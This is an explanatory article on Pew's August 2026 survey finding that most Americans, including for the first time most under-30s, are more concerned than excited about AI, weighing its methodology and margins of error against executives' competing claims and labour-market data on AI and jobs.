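# Media and technology-industry reaction to Pew's August 2026 survey on concern about AI

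## What Pew asked and what it found

On 18 August 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, reported that 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life. Among adults under 30, 55% felt this way, the first majority Pew had recorded in that age group. News outlets in several countries presented the result as a gap between what the AI industry promises and how the public feels. They discussed it alongside both distrust of technology leaders and attempts by executives to calm fears about jobs. Axios published *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) the same day, and ThePrint, in New Delhi, followed with *Young Americans see more risk than reward in AI* (2026).

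Pew based its August 2026 release on two questions, each with a short list of fixed answers.

### The people who answered

Pew is nonpartisan and takes no policy positions. Its parent and main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults that Pew conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. The figures were about seven weeks old when the press got them.

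All 3,488 respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing group of randomly recruited adults. To recruit them, Pew draws home addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers between 90% and 98% of the population, writes to those households, and invites the adult whose birthday comes next. People cannot join without an invitation. In June, 3,362 people answered online and 126 by telephone, in English or Spanish, for $5 to $20 each.

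Of the 4,069 panel members whom Pew approached in June, 86% took part, but the response rate falls to about 3% when losses at earlier stages are included. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists those stages: 12% of the people Pew first contacted answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, and 40% of the joiners were still active in June 2026 (0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.03). Pew tries to correct for these losses by weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the population on age, sex, education, race, religion, party, 2024 vote, frequency of internet use and several other traits. Weighting corrects imbalances in those traits, but not any difference in views about AI between the missing 97% and participants who share their traits.

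Even with 3% left, recruiting from random addresses has an advantage over the cheaper alternative, an opt-in panel. Members of opt-in panels volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement that offers rewards for taking surveys. In a probability-based panel such as Pew's, the pollster knows each address's chance of selection and can use it to calculate how far a result might be off because of random sampling. Nobody knows that chance for volunteers, so the calculation has no sound basis.

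For *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults in 2021, using three probability-based samples and three opt-in ones. It then compared the answers with government data on 28 subjects, such as voting and health. The probability-based samples differed from the government figures by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The gap was much larger for people aged 18 to 29, with average errors of 3.6 and 11.2 points.

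Part of the problem is people who rush through surveys for the money and lie about who they are. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, described an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults in which 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. That question and three other trap questions together caught 18% of the sample, and people who gave their age as 18 to 29 were especially likely to be caught. Removing those cases reduced the share of written answers that looked like gibberish, pasted text or replies to some other question from 12% to 7%.

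So the recruitment method matters a good deal for a poll whose headline concerns people under 30. Not everyone in polling accepts Pew's ranking of the methods. Enns and Marshall (2026) argued in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that pollsters should stop treating random recruitment as shorthand for accuracy. They work for Verasight, a firm that conducts both kinds of survey, while Pew was grading its own method. In Pew's test, all three probability-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who vote are also more likely to answer surveys. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew, grants in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling that opt-in polls can match random ones on the opinion of all adults, but criticizes their figures for young adults and for rare behaviors.

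### The wording

Pew Research Center (2026) asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel overall. They could choose "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Pew varied the order of the first two options so that neither gained from its position, and always put the third last. The question had no "not sure" option, and about 1% of respondents gave no answer.

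In the other question, Pew asked people whether they think artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. On this question, people could also say they were not sure.

Pew has asked the question about feelings six times since 2021 and has changed the wording once. The 2021 version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and opened with a sentence explaining what such programs do. The change probably had little effect on the comparison, because the 2022 survey, which used today's wording, produced almost the same result. Pew also added telephone interviews in 2024 to what had been an online survey, but only 126 of the 3,488 responses came by phone, too few to shift a national figure by much.

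### Six years of answers

The table gives the percentage who chose "more concerned than excited" in each survey.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

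The national share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Nearly all of that increase came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the share jumped 14 points to 52%. It has been flat since. The other answers have also barely changed since 2023. The share equally concerned and excited went from 36% to 37%, and the share more excited than concerned went from 10% to 9%.

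Although the total was flat, concern among the under-30s rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell in every survey after 2023, from 59% to 47%. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose three points among people in their 30s and 40s and fell two points in the oldest group, so the rise among the under-30s and the fall among those aged 50 to 64 roughly cancelled out.

McClain and Park report in their table that concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, but they do not discuss it. In 2023, concern rose with each older age group, from 42% of the youngest to 61% of the oldest. By 2026 that pattern had disappeared because younger people had become more worried and some older people less so, leaving Americans aged 50 to 64 the least concerned.

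The share of young adults who are more excited than concerned has also dropped, from a quarter in 2021, the highest of any age group, to 11% in 2026. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, wrote that the youngest adults had gone from the group most enthusiastic about AI to one of the most skeptical. That description fits the concern figures, but young adults' excitement is still about level with that of people aged 30 to 49 (12%) and well above that of people over 65 (4%).

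In 2026, 71% of people nationally expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Another 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. The share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, about level with the 30-to-49s (74%) and the 50-to-64s (72%). Among the over-65s, the share was 63%.

### Which changes are larger than chance

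Pew puts the margin of error for the full sample at plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, at the 95% confidence level. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that if Pew ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would be within the margin of error of the figure for the whole population. The 95% confidence interval for the 52% figure is therefore 50.2% to 53.8%.

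A comparison between two surveys has two lots of luck in it, so its margin is wider than either survey's own. It is not as wide as the two added together, since the errors will often partly offset each other. The usual method is to square each margin, add the squares and take the square root. In 2025 the national margin was 1.6 points, so for the change from 2025 to 2026:

√(1.6² + 1.8²) = √5.80 ≈ 2.4 points

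The 2-point rise from 50% to 52% is smaller than the 2.4-point margin of error for the change. The true change could be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4, so these two surveys don't show whether Americans as a whole grew more concerned over the year.

The margin of error is larger for adults under 30 because the sample includes far fewer of them. Pew Research Center (2025) had 761 respondents aged 18 to 29 and a margin of 4.2 points for that group. For 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which drew on the same June survey, reports 569 respondents in that age group and a margin of 4.7 points.

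√(4.2² + 4.7²) = √39.73 ≈ 6.3 points

Concern in this group rose from 47% to 55%, an 8-point increase that exceeds the 6.3-point margin of error for the change. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, somewhere between about 2 and 14 points. Pew publishes whole numbers, so the unrounded rise could be as small as 7 points, which would still exceed the margin. Concern had also risen 8 points the year before, and Pew advises putting more trust in a run of polls that show the same trend than in any single pair.

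The same calculation for people aged 50 to 64 gives a margin of 4.7 points, so rounding makes it unclear whether their 5-point fall in the past year exceeds the margin. Their 12-point fall since 2023 is larger than any plausible margin. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) records 11,201 respondents in that year's survey, over three times as many as in 2026, and roughly a quarter of them would have been in this age group.

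The evidence for a "first majority" among young adults is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. The result was 55% with a margin of error of 4.7 points, giving a range of 50.3% to 59.7%, so the low end is barely above half. Chance could explain the gap between under-30s and people aged 30 to 49, at 51%, and also the gap between under-30s and over-65s. McClain and Park call young adults' concern "on par" with that of these two groups. Only the gap between under-30s and people aged 50 to 64 is too large for chance to explain.

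These calculations assume the two samples are unrelated, but Pew drew both from one panel. If some people answered in both years, the real margin for a change would, if anything, be slightly smaller. The bigger limitation is that a margin of error covers only chance differences in who ended up in the sample, not the effects of question wording or of people who never replied. In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Kennedy, as Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" and said it was the only measure of uncertainty pollsters gave the public.

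### What the answers leave open

The answer "more concerned than excited" compares two feelings without measuring how strong either one is. Someone who is mildly uneasy about AI and not at all excited picks the same answer as someone who loses sleep over it, so the 52% who chose it can't all be assumed to be alarmed. A flat trend also does not prove that feelings have stayed the same. People who already gave the concerned answer in 2023 may have become far more worried since, and the percentage would not change.

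The 37% who feel equally concerned and excited also make the results harder to summarize, because they have concerns too. It would be accurate to report either that 89% of Americans are at least as concerned as they are excited or that 46% are not more concerned than excited.

Neither question measures opposition to AI, such as wanting it stopped, slowed or regulated. Trust in AI companies and their leaders is also outside both questions. Concern is clearly related to use of AI but does not always prevent it. Kikuchi and colleagues found in the same survey that 21% of adults who were more concerned than excited used AI chatbots for health information, such as help with symptoms or lab results, compared with 60% of those who were more excited.

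Pew published the results on concern and on jobs together, but McClain and Park do not say that one caused the other. They note that job loss was one of the top reasons for concern in 2021, but they give no breakdown to show whether the people who expect fewer jobs are the same people who feel more concerned. Expecting fewer jobs across the country over 20 years is also different from fearing the loss of one's own job.

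Expectations about jobs and concern about AI did not move together in every age group. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs rose 12 points and their concern rose 16. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs went from 69% to 72%, a change small enough to be chance, while concern fell from 56% to 47%. Across all adults, the jobs figure rose 7 points and the concern figure rose 1. If pessimism about jobs were driving concern among adults overall, those two figures should have risen together. It could still be driving concern among the young, but the answers to these two questions aren't enough to tell.

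A year earlier, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to give the main reason in their own words. Of these, 22% said that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think, and 9% cited job loss. The August 2026 release included no such question.

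## What technology executives said about jobs before the survey

In the year before Pew's survey, the heads of the big AI companies contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves, about AI's effect on jobs. Some of the most reassuring statements came in the four weeks before Pew began the survey on 22 June 2026. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called AI a lazy excuse for layoffs, Sam Altman of OpenAI played down talk of a "jobs apocalypse", and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, predicted that AI would leave employers short of workers. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* later contrasted all three statements with Pew's figures. Much of the alarm they were responding to had come from inside the industry, above all from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

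### Amodei's warnings

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* published on 28 May 2025, Amodei said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect. Although he said only that this could happen, he gave figures and a time frame, which makes his claim easier to check than anything Altman, Huang or Bezos said.

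Amodei's phrase "serious employment crisis" comes from Fox News, which the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* quoted on 20 April 2026. Public TV, an Indian broadcaster, published a longer version when the remark circulated again in May. In that version, Amodei worries that AI will first help junior staff with work such as summarizing documents and preparing financial reports, and soon replace them. He says "It's hard to predict the future", and adds that a crisis may come as entry-level jobs run out.

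In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explained why AI might not follow the pattern of earlier machines, which took over particular kinds of work while people moved to other kinds (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", able to take on finance, law, consulting and programming at the same time. A factory worker displaced by a robot could in theory look for an office job, but an office worker displaced by AI may find that it is already doing other office jobs too.

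Dario Amodei sounded different by 5 May, when he appeared on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and get about ten times as much done. He added almost immediately that AI was moving faster than any earlier technology and might cause a "big disruption".

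Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* returned to the darker view in June. It described a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss whatever anyone did to prevent it, because AI imitates human thinking so broadly. Amodei denied being a "prophet of doom" and said he gave warnings so that governments and businesses could prepare. Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework alongside the essay, with plans for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and higher. The company expected some job displacement but said it could not tell how much.

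### Huang, Altman and Bezos

Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke first, in an interview with the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia on 25 May 2026, which Tan (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says CEOs who blame AI for layoffs*. He called the story many chief executives tell linking AI to job losses "just too lazy". "AI has just arrived. How is it possible they're already losing jobs?" he asked, arguing that companies could not have replaced people with a technology that was not yet useful. *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs* (Shibu, 2026) reported that he also said some executives blamed AI to "sound smart".

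Huang had been making versions of this case all spring. At Nvidia's conference, according to the Miami Herald, he told television host Jim Cramer that companies citing AI for staff cuts were "out of imagination", since a company with ideas would use AI to do more. Ma (2026) reported on 2 May that Huang also thought warnings of an AI apocalypse would backfire, however well meant. In February, according to Fortune (2026), Altman had also accused companies of "AI-washing" layoffs, using AI as a scapegoat for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

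Altman made his better-known statement on 26 May, the day after Huang's interview, at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) gives the fullest account. Altman said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology when it launched ChatGPT in 2022 but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". As one reason, he said he had let an AI answer his messages but went back to writing some himself because people care about dealing with a person.

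Altman's remarks were less reassuring than the headlines suggested. He gave no job figures and said that what he had once feared "still may" happen. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports that he also expected some kinds of work, including customer support, to largely disappear. The bank hosting him was among the companies that had announced AI was replacing some of their jobs. AAP reported that its chief executive, Matt Comyn, told the conference he had noticed more anxiety among the bank's staff.

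The same week, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an AI ethics conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labor "at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) discussed the two appearances together and criticized the leading labs for making it nearly impossible for the public to know what was coming.

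Bezos went furthest, saying on 17 June at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that he "totally" disagreed with people who expect AI to make humans redundant (Gioino, 2026, *'AI is going to create a labor shortage'*). He argued that people have "endless" things they want to do and that AI will remove the barriers that stop them, so demand for human effort will grow. He had already predicted "labor scarcity" on CNBC. Gioino dates that interview to May, but the Miami Herald dates it to 11 June, and a news summary published the next day fits the later date (Mishra, 2026, *AI will cause labour shortage*).

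On CNBC he had given another reason, that higher productivity lets people afford more for the same amount of work. If they respond by working less, the supply of labor shrinks. Either reason, or both, could lead to a shortage, but he did not say when it would happen or how large it would be.

All of these speakers had money at stake, which doesn't make their claims false but is a good reason to check them. OpenAI was preparing to go public at a valuation that Reuters said could reach $1 trillion. Gioino noted that Altman and Amodei had both softened their predictions ahead of their companies' share sales, though the sales don't explain Amodei's change well, since he returned to the warning in June. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on. Bezos had co-founded Prometheus, an AI startup worth roughly $41 billion, while The American Bazaar pointed out that Amazon had cut around 30,000 corporate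 jobs since late 2025, partly because of efficiencies from AI.

### What would count as evidence

The three men made different claims, though all three can sound like they are telling people to stop worrying. Each claim could be true while the others are false.

Altman claimed that the job losses had mostly not happened so far. Researchers can test that with employment figures, especially by comparing people whose work AI can do with people whose work it can't. Huang accepted that companies were laying people off but denied that AI was the reason. Totals are not much use for testing his claim, and neither are companies' explanations of their own layoffs, which he disputes. Better evidence would be whether a company really had AI doing the work of the people it laid off, or whether jobs with many tasks that AI can perform shrank faster than similar jobs with few.

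Bezos could be right even if AI is destroying many jobs today, as long as it creates more later. Evidence for his view would be unfilled vacancies, rising wages and displaced workers quickly finding jobs as good as their old ones.

### Whether jobs are disappearing

The headline figures support Altman. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). That is slightly lower than in June. Hiring had stalled, but a loss of 6,000 jobs is too small to distinguish from no change in a national payroll survey. Eighteen months after Amodei's forecast, unemployment was far below 10% and below even the mildest scenario in Anthropic's framework. His five-year window runs until May 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed yet, but the unemployment rate shows no sign of it so far.

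Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in a July essay that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market (summarized in Lichtenberg, 2026). He found that unemployment had not worsened among workers in jobs where people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His explanation was that AI's abilities are uneven. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes. Yale University's Budget Lab had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, when it found that the mix of occupations had barely shifted since ChatGPT appeared.

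But the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the harm Amodei described, which was about first jobs. The government classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. Graduates who have never had a job don't have one, so a comparison like McCrory's can miss them. McCrory himself noted that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened over the past year.

Other researchers have found the same thing. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which put employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations about 19% below the level its researchers would otherwise have expected. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a Harvard study, which found that startups built around AI hire fewer juniors and more experienced staff. Startups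 employ few people, so this can't explain much of the national trend, but it hints at how companies might staff themselves when they have no existing workforce to protect. Layoff counts don't include juniors who were never hired.

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* in November 2026, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to people never being hired, with AI as one possible cause. Unlike the fall of 700,000, the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is debatable after a pandemic in which technology companies hired heavily and then cut back.

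Altman was right that there had been no collapse. His claim that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level jobs than he had expected didn't mean that entry-level workers were fine. He also predicted that there would be no "jobs apocalypse", but figures up to the end of 2026 can't show whether he was right.

### Whether AI is the cause

Reports on AI layoffs draw on several figures that are easily confused.

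| Figure | What it measures | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54,836 | Announced layoffs for which US companies cited AI, as counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas | 2025 |
| 87,714 | The same | January to May 2026 |
| 208,000 | Corporate layoffs attributed to AI, as counted by Goldman Sachs | May 2023 to October 2026 |
| 502,000 | Jobs that finance chiefs expected AI to cut | 2026 |
| 11,000 or 16,000 a month | Goldman Sachs's estimates of US jobs lost to AI | Mid-2026 |

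The two counts by Challenger, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, and Goldman's lower monthly estimate come from Barchart. Goldman's higher estimate comes from Gioino. The 502,000 figure, equal to 0.4% of jobs, comes from a survey in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Fortune (2026) reported that 44% of the finance chiefs surveyed planned some AI-related cuts. The figure is more than twice what Goldman counted in three and a half years, so either the finance chiefs overestimated or most of the cuts were unannounced, such as not replacing people who leave.

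The 208,000 figure became the best known after *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported it on 4 December. It averages about 5,000 a month, in an economy with roughly 125 million jobs according to the finance chiefs' survey. Goldman's estimates of jobs lost are two or three times that average, which makes sense if AI also reduces hiring. But Faisal points out that the bank has not shown how it attributes a layoff to AI. If it relies on companies' own explanations, the total can't be used to answer Huang, because it would include layoffs at every company that used AI as an excuse.

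The speed at which the numbers move lends some support to his suspicion. Shibu, writing on 27 May, put Challenger's count for the year so far at 49,135. By the end of May it was 87,714, which implies roughly 38,000 in a single month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman counted about 1,200 for October. CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the bank's report, adds that companies had gone back to blaming markets and the economy. A few big announcements can swing a monthly total, and the two firms may count differently. But AI's ability to replace people did not fall thirtyfold between May and October, so at least some of the swing must come from when companies make their announcements and what they choose to say in them. Deutsche Bank analysts had warned that "AI redundancy washing" would be a significant feature of 2026.

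Huang's argument about timing works well for layoffs in 2023 and 2024, but it gets weaker as the technology improves, and it doesn't cover every case even now. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said it had cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because AI agents were doing the work. Customer support is also the job that Altman expects to mostly disappear.

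The better evidence against Huang comes from patterns across industries, which do not depend on what any company says. Sarah Dong, a strategist at Goldman, found the job market weak in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, where AI tools are already widely used. Unemployment among early-career technology workers had risen above the technology industry's average. In August the bank had called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October it also saw them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. This is still a correlation. Technology companies that over-hired in the pandemic would have cut back with or without AI, and they are also its heaviest users. The spread into other industries is harder to explain by over-hiring at technology companies.

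Huang was probably right about many companies, but he went too far when he suggested that AI was too new for anyone to have lost a job to it.

### Whether new jobs will replace the old ones

Pew asked about the next 20 years, so Bezos's prediction most directly contradicts the public's answers. Only 5% of Americans expected AI to lead to more jobs.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has a more developed argument for the same conclusion. He calls it the "Jevons employment effect", after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power. Slok argues that if AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper, more people buy them, and the country may need more lawyers.

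Whether it does depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by *k* and the price falls by the same factor. Economists measure the response with the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price drops by 1%. Purchases then grow by a factor of *k^ε*, and since each worker produces *k* times as much, the number of workers needed changes by:

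*k^ε ÷ k = k^(ε − 1)*

Employment grows if the elasticity *ε* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. With *k* = 10, the country needs about 58% more lawyers if the elasticity is 1.2, and 68% fewer if it is 0.5. Similarly, in Amodei's example of a job that is 90% automated, one person does the work of ten, so everyone keeps their job only if customers want ten times as much of that work. That is plausible for software, but much less so for payroll processing or tax returns.

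The formula also assumes that people do the extra work. If AI can do the new tasks as easily as the old ones, demand can grow without any new jobs. This is Amodei's "general labor substitute" argument, and his main disagreement with Slok. Evidence from past technologies can't settle it, because none of them could do most kinds of office work.

The other difficulty is speed, because customers need time to find uses for cheaper services and workers need time to retrain. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei wrote that the pace of AI might overwhelm mechanisms like the one Jevons described. Lichtenberg noted that even if the total number of jobs does not fall, the gains may go to a law firm's partners while its first-year associates lose their document review work. Dimon, who shares Slok's optimism, conceded that a town that loses its factory does not always end up better off.

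So far there is no labor shortage. By McCrory's account, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people in June, and by November hiring had stalled. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that people who lose jobs to AI take about five weeks longer to find work, with those aged 35 and over hit hardest. A labor shortage should make those searches shorter.

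AI has created jobs in construction. Goldman estimates that data center building has pushed construction employment 319,000 above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in its early June report. Headlines compared this with the 208,000 layoffs, but one figure can't be subtracted from the other, because the first estimates employment relative to a trend and the second counts layoffs. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers are likely to become electricians. These jobs come from spending on AI, whereas Bezos and Slok were talking about jobs that come from using it.

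Slok thinks it is too early to see AI's effects. "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data," he wrote in a post that Fortune quoted. He compared AI with the personal computer, which took years to show up in productivity figures, and suggested that AI's effects could follow a J-curve, with a slow start followed by a surge. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the new jobs should be here by now, but Amodei could make the same argument, since the surge could also bring layoffs.

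Goldman's economists expect the layoffs to come later. In their 2027 outlook, quoted in Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, they predict another year of "low-hire, low-fire" full employment, with displacement growing after that. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the bank's Joseph Briggs reasons that companies have historically put off automation layoffs until downturns. If he is right, a calm job market in a growing economy is little help in predicting what will happen in the next recession. Skeptics cited in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) say bosses keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output.

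Edwards, an economist whom Platformer interviewed, also rejects the idea of mass job loss, and objects to writing off American workers as unable to ever work again. But she thinks the US is badly unprepared if she is wrong, and would start by overhauling unemployment insurance and healthcare. Amodei and Dimon disagree about how bad things will get, but both want the government to pay for retraining and support the wages of people who have to take worse jobs.

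## Earlier polls on trust in AI and its leaders

In coverage of Pew's August survey, the executives who had argued about jobs appeared again, this time as people the public did not trust. Pew had not asked about them, and the evidence of distrust came mainly from a poll of 18-to-34-year-olds that the business channel CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab published on 13 August 2026, five days before Pew's release. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, moved directly from Pew's figures to CNBC's, and The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) presented the two together.

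Pew had asked about trust in AI companies, though not in the people who run them, in August 2024 and again in February 2026.

### Experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct measure of the gap between people who work on AI and everyone else. Pew put the same questions to 5,410 members of its American Trends Panel in August 2024 and to 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October 2024, and published the comparison in April 2025. The table gives the percentage of each group who chose each answer.

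| Answer | Experts | US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI is more likely to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| AI is more likely to harm them personally | 15 | 43 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 |
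| AI will lead to more jobs over 20 years | 19 | 5 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55 | 59 |

The public and the experts differed most on whether AI would benefit them personally. A third of the public could not say whether AI would help or harm them, compared with 9% of the experts. The experts were less pessimistic than the public about the number of jobs, but twice as many of them expected fewer jobs as expected more. Bezos's prediction of a labor shortage would have been a minority view among the experts too.

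The public and the experts nearly agreed on whether companies would behave responsibly. More than half of the experts had little or no confidence that US companies would, so the public's distrust is hard to attribute to a poor understanding of the technology.

Only 21% of the "experts" surveyed by Pew Research Center (2025) worked at private companies, so their answers should not be read as the industry's view. Two-thirds worked at colleges or universities, and four in ten were students. Pew built its list from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences and emailed everyone whose address it could find, nearly 8,000 people. About 12% responded. Pew could not weight the answers because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts, and it warns that the results describe only the people who replied.

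Of the roughly 210 company employees, 54% were more excited than concerned, compared with 45% of the academics. Only 39% of the company employees had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 60% of the academics. The figures for all experts therefore probably understate the gap between the industry and the public. Even the company group only loosely represents the AI industry, because a bank's data scientist who spoke at a finance conference would count, and there is no evidence that the group included many chief executives.

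Among people under 30, 81% of experts expected AI to benefit them, compared with 33% of the public, so age alone did not explain the gap.

### Pew's survey of February 2026

Pew Research Center published *Americans and AI 2026* on 17 June 2026, five days before it began interviewing for the August release. For that report, Pew surveyed 5,119 members of the same panel between 17 and 23 February.

Forty-nine percent of adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly. About a quarter used them daily. Among people under 50, 57% used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older people.

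More use had not brought more optimism. Asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. Nearly two-thirds (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. Pew's chapter on age, McClain (2026), in *How Americans' opinions and use of AI differ by age*, picked out young adults as the most pessimistic on both counts:

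| Expect a negative effect on | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | 48 | 39 | 37 |
| Them personally | 37 | 30 | 28 |

In August 2024, 31% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on "the U.S." to be negative, slightly below the national figure of 35%. By February 2026, 48% expected a negative impact on "society", well above the national 40%. The change in wording makes the size of the rise unreliable, but it can't easily explain why young adults moved 17 points while the country moved 5. Young adults had therefore become more negative about AI some months before the August 2026 survey put the shift in the headlines.

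The personal figures cannot be compared in the same way, because the answer options changed. In 2024, people had to choose between harm, benefit and "not sure", and 43% chose harm. In 2026, 31% chose harm, but people could also say that AI would affect them equally for good and ill, and 27% did.

Pew asked its question about companies in the same words in both surveys, and each time 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

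Pew's measure of trust in companies stayed level during 18 months in which chatbot use grew by about half. That fits poorly with a popular reading of the August survey, expressed by Tangermann, that the rise in concern since 2021 means people trust AI less the more they see of it. The August question was also about concern, not trust. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) does describe a decline in young people's trust in technology and social media firms, but that decline had been going on for a decade, so much of it would have come before chatbots were in wide use.

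### The Annenberg surveys

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, provides a check from outside Pew. It is dated 10 August and covers two waves of a probability-based online panel. The center interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, which included the week of Pew's survey. The summer wave had a margin of error of 3.5 points. Because 1,241 people took part in both waves, the center could also see whether individuals had changed their minds.

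In the spring, 42% of respondents expected AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years to be negative, compared with 39% in the summer, a difference well within the range of chance. Under-30s were the most negative age group in both waves, at 53% and then 47%. Each wave included little more than 200 people of that age, so the margin of error for either figure is close to 9 points and the apparent fall means very little.

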